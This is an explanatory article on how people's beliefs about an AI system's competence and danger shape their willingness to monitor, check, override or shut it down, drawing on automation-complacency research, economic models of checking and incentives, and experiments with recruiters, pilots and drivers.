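# How beliefs about AI capability affect people's willingness to oversee AI systems or shut them down

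## What overseeing a system involves, and what perceived capability means

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to keep the system from causing harm. They watch it run, check its output, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. How much of this work people do depends on their time, their training, their authority to intervene and what they believe about the system. Someone who thinks a system is very good at its task has less reason to look for mistakes, while someone who thinks it is poor may reject good work or see no need to guard against such a weak system.

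A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's machine. In manual mode, the agent waits for the developer's approval before running a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by the AI company Anthropic about its own agent, this adds up to dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and users approve nearly all of them. After approving ninety-nine requests to list files, run tests and install a library, a developer might only glance at the hundredth before approving it, even though it deletes a directory.

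Clicking to approve is usually correct, since most of the commands are probably safe and routine. But the developer becomes less attentive with each harmless request. This is called approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone must repeatedly approve actions that are nearly always harmless. Approving out of habit gives no protection against the rare harmful command.

### Four acts and what they cost

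Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, where intervening ranges from correcting a single output to halting a process or retraining the system. A finer division is more useful for studying beliefs, because a belief can affect one act of oversight without affecting another. For example, a developer overseeing an AI agent can watch it work, check a command, override that command or shut the agent down.

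Watching means monitoring the system for signs of a problem as it runs. This takes attention that the developer would rather give to other work, and people can't sustain it for long. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on older studies of vigilance to put the limit at about half an hour for even a highly motivated person watching a display on which very little happens.

Checking means finding out whether a single output is right. Reading the deletion command takes seconds, but finding out whether any other program needs that directory might take ten minutes and some knowledge of the project. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more factors, the person cannot verify those decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The work of checking can also outweigh the benefit of the help. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a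 computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Overriding a system means replacing its decision with one's own. The person overriding it has to produce a better answer and take responsibility for it. Even a little extra effort seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions that carried an AI label. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. Overriding also takes skill. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched an automated process for months loses skill at controlling it, and may make it oscillate around its target after taking over.

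Shutting a system down prevents everything it would have gone on to do, good and bad. The developer is left with a half-finished task. An aircraft crew can't simply switch the system off, because they have to stabilise the plane and keep it flying. Bainbridge advised automating shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which leaves people to decide when stopping is expensive. Gaube and colleagues also point to reputational damage and the risk that the intervention is itself the mistake.

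Beliefs affect oversight early, when a person interprets a warning sign. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on, and prior beliefs shape how they interpret each cue. For example, a command might look odd in a way that is ten times as common among harmful commands as among safe ones. A developer who thinks one command in 100 is harmful should then put the chance of harm at about 9%, while a developer who thinks one in 1,000 is harmful should put it at about 1%. Both have reasoned correctly about the same command, but only the first has much reason to stop and inspect it.

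### Perceived capability

Perceived capability is what a person believes a system can do and how reliably, whether or not the belief is true. It is easy to confuse with several related concepts.

Perceived capability can differ from actual capability. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on when people rely on machines, collected cases where the two differed. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. After the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People can also trust machines too little. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

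Trust is closer to perceived capability, but the literature often uses the word for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour alike. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to rely on the system, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived capability belongs at the start of this chain and oversight at the end. A person's general disposition to trust is a separate concept. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this disposition did not predict how far people relied on AI assistance.

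Liking a system can also lead people to accept it, even without any belief that it is competent. Lee and See report that people more readily accept software whose manner resembles their own, with dominant users tending to prefer a program that tells them what they should definitely do and submissive users one that says "perhaps". Neither phrasing indicates whether the advice is right.

### Competence and danger

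Perceived capability also includes two separate beliefs, a *competence belief* that a system does its task well and a *danger belief* that it could do serious harm. Research on trust between people contains a similar distinction. Lee and See, following earlier work, name three grounds for trusting someone: ability, integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and benevolence (wanting what the other person wants). Competence belief is about ability. Danger belief can rest on doubts about integrity or benevolence, but it doesn't have to, because a well-meant system with access to the wrong files can do a lot of damage by mistake.

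| | The person thinks it could do serious harm | The person thinks it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The person thinks it is competent** | A coding agent with access to a company's live database. Its competence is a reason to wave commands through; the danger is a reason to read every one. | A spelling checker. Few people check it closely, and nobody thinks about stopping it. |
| **The person thinks it is incompetent** | A self-driving system that keeps drifting toward the lane marking. The driver watches constantly, takes over early or refuses to use it. | A clumsy shopping chatbot. Customers ignore its answers, and nobody asks what customer data it can reach. |

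In the top left cell, the two beliefs have opposite effects, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question. In the bottom right cell, people can wrongly conclude that a system cannot hurt anyone because it is bad at a particular task. The two beliefs are also linked. For example, an agent that is good at finding security flaws is more dangerous because of that skill. So if someone persuades the public that a system is less capable than it seemed, people may check its answers more but guard against it less.

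There is some direct evidence that danger raises oversight. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch videos on a tablet. In a drive with heavy rain, poor visibility and money at stake, the drivers trusted the system less, monitored it more and took the wheel more often than in a sunny drive. The support is loose because the car also swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times in the risky drive, so it looked less competent as well as more dangerous, and everyone drove the low-risk route first. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of believing the car is dangerous from the effect of believing it is less competent.

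### Where the ideas come from, and the vocabulary

Most of the concepts here are older than modern AI. Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and flight decks. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called it a more serious irony that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge doubted the usual fixes. Alarms can fail, and someone has to notice when they do. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The best systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spending on operator training.

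In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is choosing to switch it on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly after false alarms, which are hard to avoid when faults are rare. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal cases, about ten alarms in eleven will be false. Operators will learn to ignore the alarm even though it is excellent by most standards. *Abuse* is designers or managers automating a job without regard for the effects on the people still doing it. Under this last category, whoever designed a repetitive job shares the blame when an operator starts approving things carelessly.

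Later researchers broke misuse into two overlapping problems. *Automation complacency* is watching or checking an automated system too little because people expect it to work, as when the developer stops reading commands after a quiet week. *Automation bias* is giving a system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) divides automation bias into omission and commission errors. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a bleed on a brain scan because the software did not mark it, and a commission error by reporting a bleed that the image does not show because the software marked one. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and bias share a cause in how people allocate attention, so a failure will not always fit under just one of these terms.

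*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite fault. People rely on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. For example, a sales manager might drop a forecasting model after one bad month, even though its forecasts are still more accurate than the manager's own.

*Calibration* is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it actually is. Someone who expects a translation tool to get nine sentences in ten right, and is correct about that, is well calibrated. But people can be right about a system's average reliability and still misjudge it on particular tasks. Suppose a coding agent is right 98% of the time on routine edits and 82% of the time on database commands, and does equal amounts of both. A developer who expects 90% on each is right about the average but trusts the edits too little and the database commands too much.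 Lee and See therefore also ask for *specificity*, meaning that trust should match the system's reliability at each function and at each moment.

A *silent error* is a mistake that triggers no warning, so only someone who looks for it will find it. An example is a function that runs without crashing but returns the wrong total. Bainbridge warned that control systems can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Perceived capability does the most damage when errors are silent, because an obvious failure corrects the belief by itself.

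### What people report and what they do

The easiest way to study this subject is to ask people how much they trust a system, and their answers have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though people don't always act on their intentions.

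Studies that measure behaviour as well as stated trust often find that the two differ. In the experiment behind *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), an automated adviser grew more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Trust ratings did not change in either group, but dependence on the advice rose in the first and fell in the second. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which used interviews and think-aloud sessions, found students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, largely because it was socially easier to approach. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) lists one study where ratings and behaviour agreed closely and others where they did not. In one of the latter, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it, so believing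 a system is unreliable does not guarantee that people will check it.

Even a perfect trust scale would leave a deeper problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that neither trust nor the amount of reliance shows whether people relied on the system when it was right. They distinguish *overreliance*, accepting a system's wrong outputs, from *underreliance*, rejecting its right ones. Suppose two overseers each see 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, and each override ten. If one overrides the ten wrong outputs and the other overrides ten right ones, they have the same override rate, even though the second caught none of the errors.

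Behavioural measures of oversight depend on knowing which of the system's outputs are wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of a system's errors that a person notices, and researchers usually measure it by planting errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, had participants flag mistakes in an AI system's reasoning. The *override rate* is most informative when reported separately for right and wrong outputs. In many experiments, people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again, so researchers can see when the advice changed their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. However, people who must commit to an answer first may think harder about the advice than they would at work. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the laboratory evidence is a weaker guide to how experts such as radiologists or engineers behave.

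*Time spent* on an output is easy to record but hard to interpret, because people may take longer because they are careful or because they are confused. *Hesitation*, which is delay or reluctance in stopping a system once there is a reason to stop it, is ambiguous in the same way. A ten-second pause before someone presses the off switch means little unless it is compared with the pause of someone in the same position whose machine seemed less capable.

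## Why checking pays less when a system seems more reliable

Every check takes time, but a check is useful only if it finds an error. Even an attentive, unbiased person will therefore check a system less if it seems reliable enough, and simple arithmetic shows how reliable it must seem before they stop.

### The checking threshold

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to check an item, such as a command from a coding agent. Checking is worthwhile when

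believed error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

If an uncaught error costs $1,000, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes $10 worth of time, the overseer can expect checking to pay when they believe the error rate is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%.

If the overseer believes that 1% of items are wrong when the true rate is 2%, they stop checking and lose an average of $20 an item. Checking everything would have cost $14 an item, with $10 for the check and $4 for the errors it misses. The opposite mistake costs less. If the overseer believes the rate is 2% when it is 1%, they check everything and spend $12 an item, when not checking would have cost $10. A needless check wastes at most the $10 it costs, but skipping a needed one can lose much more.

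The loss in this formula is also a belief. If the overseer comes to think that an error would cost $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.625%, and someone who believes in a 1% error rate starts checking again because their belief about the system's danger has changed, even though their belief about its competence has not. The two beliefs multiply, so a person who halves their estimate of the error rate and doubles their estimate of the loss will check exactly as much as before. If the loss is $1 million, checking pays even at one error in 80,000. Deciding whether to check a system therefore requires estimating both its reliability and the cost of an error.

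Perceived capability can also reduce checking by lowering the share of errors people expect to catch. A junior developer who thinks an agent writes better code than they do may doubt that they would spot its mistakes. If they expect to catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, their threshold for checking doubles to 2.5%.

The rule is all or nothing, so a small change in belief near the threshold can end checking altogether. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a more elaborate model, where workers choose both whether to give a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. In that model, an arbitrarily small difference in two workers' ability to detect errors can lead one to check carefully and the other not to check at all. Checking across a whole department would probably change more gradually, since its members have different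 thresholds.

### A model in which better AI leads to worse decisions

If people check less as a system improves, their lost effort might outweigh the improvement. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes an early model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which a better AI system can hurt a firm because employees put in less effort.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, built a simpler model and tested it on recruiters. A recruiter has to hire or reject a candidate who is either good or bad. An AI system gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The system's precision, *a*, determines how much the score reveals. At *a* = 1 the score is pure noise, and as *a* grows, good candidates' scores bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0. (The density of scores is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1)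 for bad ones.) If good and bad candidates are equally common, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can act on the probability that a candidate is good, or make an effort to learn the truth for certain. A right decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts *C*, so investigating yields 1 − *C*. This is better than acting on the probability only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* = 0.1, the recruiter investigates anyone whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%. At a precision of 2, those are the candidates with scores from 0.1 to 0.9. At a precision of 3, the same score is stronger evidence, so the recruiter investigates only those with scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

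Dell'Acqua's first theorem is that a more precise AI can make joint decisions less accurate. The recruiter makes no mistakes at either extreme, investigating everyone when the AI is useless and nobody when it is perfect. In between, the recruiter sometimes trusts a misleading score, so joint accuracy falls and then rises as the AI becomes more precise. The second theorem is that underestimating the AI makes joint decisions more accurate, because the recruiter investigates candidates they would otherwise have accepted without investigation. The table gives a worked example of both theorems for *C* = 0.1.

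| The AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Joint accuracy | Right decisions per 100, minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (*a* = 1) | 100% | 100% | 90.0 |
| 75% (*a* = 2) | 80% | 99.0% | 91.0 |
| 87.5% (*a* = 3) | 41% | 98.4% | 94.4 |
| 96.9% (*a* = 5) | 10% | 99.3% | 98.4 |
| 87.5%, but the recruiter believes it is 75% | 73% | 99.9% | 92.6 |

The last column counts effort as well as accuracy. Underestimating the AI prevents about 1.5 mistakes per 100 candidates, but it takes 32 extra investigations, an effort worth 3.2 right decisions, so the overall result is worse. With effort counted, the better AI also gives the better result in every row, even where joint accuracy falls. Both theorems are about accuracy alone. That may be the right measure for a candidate, who suffers from a wrong rejection and doesn't pay for the recruiter's time, but deciding how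 the recruiter should spend that time requires counting effort too.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built the worker's time into their model from the start. Their worker has a fixed number of hours to spread over projects. The worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the attempt. A longer review fixes more failures but leaves time for fewer projects. Suppose setup takes an hour, an hour of review fixes 63% of failed attempts, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time by itself. In 100 hours:

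- A worker who knows how good the AI is reviews each project for about 36 minutes and completes 38.5 projects successfully.
- A worker who thinks the AI contributes nothing reviews for 69 minutes. More of this worker's projects succeed (78% against 62%), but there are fewer of them, and only 36.2 succeed in total.
- A worker who thinks the AI succeeds at least half the time does no review, and 30 projects succeed. The same worker would have managed 31.8 without any AI.

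Qi and Wang prove that in their model, underestimating the AI never raises the worker's output, and neither does underestimating it further. If the worker overestimates the AI by enough, a better AI can lower output over some range, because the worker cuts review time faster than the AI improves. But a firm that pays for each use of the AI wants fewer and more careful projects than the worker does, so a worker who somewhat underestimates the AI may still earn the firm more.

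Dell'Acqua's second theorem also assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than an overconfident person. Such cases are common. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Alex Moehring and collaborators' study of hundreds of radiologists. An AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who had the tool did no better on average than those without it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. So underestimating an AI improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the cases they decide themselves instead of leaving to it.

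### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for interview purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could score that ability. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. One group had no AI help, and the other three received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Everyone did the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, if any, and got feedback on all twelve. The main results come from the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

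| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20.2 seconds | +10.0 † | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | +0.66 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Right interview decisions | 72.3% | +3.1 points † | +2.1 points | +12.5 points † |
| Ten-point accuracy score | 7.08 | +0.29 † | +0.08 | +0.76 † |

The AI columns give differences from the group without AI, except in the row on following the AI. A dagger marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

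Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% more time on each application than those with no AI, and clearly more than those with the 85% AI. Clicks, the other measure of effort, barely differed between groups. The evidence for the headline result, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, is weak. The 75% group made the right decision one percentage point more often than the 85% group, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference approached or reached significance only on the ten-point score, which also counts how confident recruiters were (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

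The pattern of effort doesn't fit the model very well either. The model predicts that recruiters work hardest with no AI and work less as the AI improves. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on applications as those with none, so "falling asleep" doesn't describe them well. The 75% AI made people work *more* than they would have alone. A mediocre AI may create extra work because the recruiter has to decide what to do each time they disagree with it.

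Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the study, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done better alone than with recruiters, who were right about 74% of the time when using it. They overrode it in roughly a quarter of cases and introduced more errors than they corrected. The assumption that effort reveals the truth is badly wrong for this task, because recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time.

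The biggest limitation for measuring the effect of beliefs is that Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, so their beliefs changed along with its quality. Recruiters might have slowed down because they had read that the AI was mediocre or because they had watched it make mistakes. The descriptions also differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect and that the wording may have mattered, and suggests mixing the descriptions to find out.

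### The human-AI contracting paradox

In the threshold example, the overseer bore the loss. Most overseers are employees, though, and their employer bears most of the loss, so the employer has to give them an incentive to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that this incentive becomes more expensive as AI gets more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

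Suppose a company cannot see whether an employee has checked an item but later learns whether the result was right, and it pays a bonus for each right result. Checking raises the chance of a right result by 0.8 times the error rate, so to cover the $10 cost of a check, the bonus must be at least $10 ÷ (error rate × 0.8). That is $125 at a 10% error rate and $1,250 at 1%. The bonus must grow as errors get rarer because an employee who approves everything then collects almost as many bonuses as one who checks carefully.

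Most of the bonus money rewards results that would have been right anyway. At a 10% error rate, the company pays $125 on 98 of every 100 items, or $12,250, to prevent $8,000 of losses. The checks are well worth doing, since they take only $1,000 worth of effort, but the company loses money by paying for them this way. With these numbers, and assuming the company can't recover the bonus by cutting basic pay, the bonus pays for itself only when the error rate is above about 12%, although checking is worth the effort from 1.25% upwards. Between those two rates, a company may respond as Bastani and Cachon predict, by holding back from using better AI, letting the AI run without real oversight, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps its employees attentive.

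Yin, Su and Li (2026) showed in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme where pay depends only on whether final results are right, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. With a simple bonus per right answer, it grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate. They also considered random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with other workers' answers, and none of these solves the problem.

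*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a similar problem with a different cause. In its model, AI makes all work easier, but it helps more with passable work than with careful work. For example, AI might cut the time for a careful report from 60 minutes to 50, and for a passable one from 40 minutes to 10. Being careful used to take an extra 20 minutes and now takes an extra 40, so the employer must pay twice as much for that care. Some firms then settle for passable work at low pay, even where careful work would create more total value.

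The impossibility result applies only when pay is based on final results alone. One way to avoid it is for the company to also record what the AI originally proposed and pay only for genuine corrections. At a 1% error rate, the bonus would still be $1,250, but the company would owe it on just eight items in every 1,000, or $10 per item averaged over all items. However, payments would become very rare as the error rate fell. At a 0.1% error rate, a diligent employee would check about 1,250 items between payments, and might reasonably prefer a steadier income.

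Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors. If the company plants errors in 5% of the AI's answers and pays $250 for each one an employee corrects, checking earns $10 an item however good the AI becomes. The employee must not be able to tell the planted errors from ordinary work. Making checks cheaper also helps. A review screen that cuts the cost of a check from $10 to $2 lowers the threshold from 1.25% to 0.25%.

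Bastani and Cachon favour systems whose weak spots are predictable. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time and its errors could be anywhere. Checking everything costs $12 an item and checking nothing costs $10, so the overseer checks nothing. If all the errors instead fall in a recognisable tenth of the items, such as commands that touch a database, the error rate there is 10%, far above the threshold at which checking pays. Checking only those items brings the total cost down to $3 an item, and the bonus needed to get an employee to do it falls from $1,250 to $125. The system is no more accurate than before, but the overseer knows which items to check. In the later Wharton discussion, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output.

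*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for targeted incentives. In its experiment, 180 people each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned a flat rate for right answers. A second earned less per right answer, plus a bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. People accepted the AI's answer 51% of the time with the flat rate, 13% with the bonus on all images and 20% with the targeted bonus. On images where people tend to do better than the AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the targeted bonus and fell slightly with the other. Overall accuracy changed by only about a percentage point either way.

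Many people gamed the bonus. Participants chose to solve an image themselves and then submitted the same answer as the AI 45% of the time when every image carried a bonus, compared with 17% when none did. Some may have honestly agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money. An employer that rewards visible signs of independent checking may see those signs even when employees do little checking.

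### When less checking is sensible

Checking less can be a sound decision rather than complacency. If the system's true error rate in the original example is 0.5%, checking everything costs $11 an item and checking nothing costs $5. The overseer is then right to stop checking, and a manager who makes them continue wastes $6 an item.

Holstein and colleagues derive a similar rule for someone choosing between accepting an AI's answer and doing the task themselves. A rational person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of effort divided by the stakes (the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one). Suppose a right answer earns $6, a wrong one loses $4, and the person values the effort of doing the task at $1. Someone who is right 85% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 76% of the time. Holstein and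 colleagues call this overreliance, because the person would have been more accurate alone. But if nobody stands to lose more than the $10 at stake, deferring isn't a mistake, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

The person deciding whether to check often doesn't bear the full loss from an error. Suppose an employee bears only $200 of each $1,000 loss, in the form of blame or a missed promotion. Checking is then worthwhile for the employee only when the error rate is above 6.25%, while the threshold for everyone affected is still 1.25%. At a 3% error rate, the employee stops checking because it isn't worth it to them, and other people bear most of the losses. Huang and colleagues show that such workers can become less valuable to an institution after it gives them AI, even if they have no bias or false beliefs. Changing who bears the loss or making checks cheaper would address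 the cause better than training workers to trust the system less, since they already know how often it is wrong.

Checking also produces information, which the simple threshold doesn't account for. An overseer who rightly stops checking at a 1% error rate won't notice if an update raises it to 2%, at least if the errors are silent. Checking one item in 20 costs an average of 50 cents per item and would eventually reveal the change. According to related work cited by Qi and Wang, false beliefs about AI persist because people often see the outcome of only the option they chose, so they may never learn from experience whether the AI's judgment or their own was better.

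The value of maintaining skill is harder to quantify. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who must be able to take over if an AI system fails, and whose skill fades on the cases they leave to it. In the model, as the AI becomes more reliable, people must work on a larger share of cases themselves to stay in practice, because they learn only from the AI's failures, which become rarer. For radiologists, the required share in the model is more than nine cases in ten. If skill grows and fades at equal rates, the share is 91% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 99% when it fails on 1%.

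This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* notes that the required share still rises as long as people learn less from checking a correct output than from diagnosing a failure. But if they learn even half as much, the share rises only from about 65% to 66%. A more modest conclusion still holds. Some checks that look wasteful now preserve people's ability to check later, and an overseer who considers only the current item will do too few of them.

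## How attention fails when automation rarely does

The overseer in the threshold example decides whether a check is worth making. Many missed failures involve no such decision. A driver can fully intend to supervise a partly automated car and still watch it hit an obstacle.

Attention usually fails in steps. After half an hour of faultless steering, the driver expects the car to keep steering well. Each look at the road confirms this, so the driver looks less often and notices an obstacle later. The driver may also lose time by assuming at first that the car will deal with it. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in each second of delay, so it may be too late to steer when the driver reacts.

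A lapse of attention needs a different remedy from a decision not to check. Raising the stakes or the pay will probably get more checking from someone who had decided it wasn't worth the effort, but it may not help someone whose attention has drifted. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) cites research in aviation, healthcare, industrial safety and security in which attention declined rapidly over time, regardless of people's expertise or motivation. The two causes can be hard to tell apart because both leave the same record of a failure that nobody caught.

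### The flight simulation experiments

The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

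For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. People seem to stop watching a machine closely once its behaviour stops changing. The result reflects steadiness as well as high reliability, since the constant condition included a routine that was always poor.

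In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when two other tasks competed for their attention and a machine seemed to be handling the third.

Seventeen years later, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the same problem in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not fix it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it. According to the review, operators who miss a fault the machine didn't flag or follow a false alert have paid too little attention to evidence that would have contradicted the machine.

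### How often should an operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Suppose a faulty reading stays on a gauge for 10 seconds, and the operator looks at the gauge once every 20 seconds. The operator will catch half of the faults. If looking more often would harm the other tasks more than the extra catches are worth, 50% is the best possible result. To call the operator complacent, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than was optimal.

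*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scored different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation and compared the best-scoring one with what people had done in earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, they should have become less efficient.

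In this model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Under the checking threshold in the previous section, reliability does matter, because checking is a waste once the error rate is low enough. Which answer is right for a given job depends on how much attention a glance takes from other work and how much harm a missed failure does, so nobody can tell from a detection rate alone whether an operator is complacent.

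### Rare failures are easier to miss

People also miss things more often simply because those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search for a target object in cluttered images, a little like luggage X-rays. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in 100 did.

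People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. When 99 searches in 100 have had no target, searchers learn to conclude quickly that there is nothing to find. They also start to require stronger evidence before reporting a target, which is partly sensible when targets are rare.

Participants in this experiment had no machine to trust, so trust cannot explain the result. The effect therefore adds to complacency. As an AI system improves, its overseer has fewer errors to find and will miss a larger share of them, even if their opinion of the system never changes. If they also come to trust the system more, they will search even less carefully. *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions* (Rich, Lowe and colleagues, 2024) gives monitoring train and aircraft networks as examples of work in which people must stay attentive but seldom need to respond. A developer approving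 a coding agent's commands is in a similar position, and approval fatigue may be partly a low-prevalence effect.

When a system makes fewer errors, the person checking it can miss a larger share of them and still miss fewer in total. In 1,000 images, a searcher who misses 7% of 500 targets misses 35, while one who misses 30% of 10 targets misses three. The low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a more reliable system, but in this example most of the benefit remains. The effect matters most when each remaining error is very harmful, or when an organisation gives a system more dangerous work, assuming that a human will catch its errors.

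### The Volvo test track

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when drivers do keep their eyes on the road. They recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving. Each sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself around a test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo drove almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

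The researchers ran three experiments, adding stronger safeguards each time.

| Drivers | What they learned beforehand | Reminders during the drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instructions: the car can drive itself, but please supervise it | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | Look at the road | 5 hit the object |
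| 30 | Classroom training, including obstacles the car would not brake for | Look at the road | 7 hit the object |
| 30 | The same classroom training | Look at the road and keep hands on the wheel | 9 hit the object |

In the first experiment, more than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders largely fixed this, and nobody in the second experiment looked away for as long as eight seconds. But the car no longer braked by itself, and 21 of the 76 drivers in the last two experiments (28%) ran into the obstacle while looking at it.

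In interviews, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although all of them had been informed of its limits. One was about to steer but held back, explaining, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." These drivers misread what they saw while supervising; they had not decided that supervision was a waste of time.

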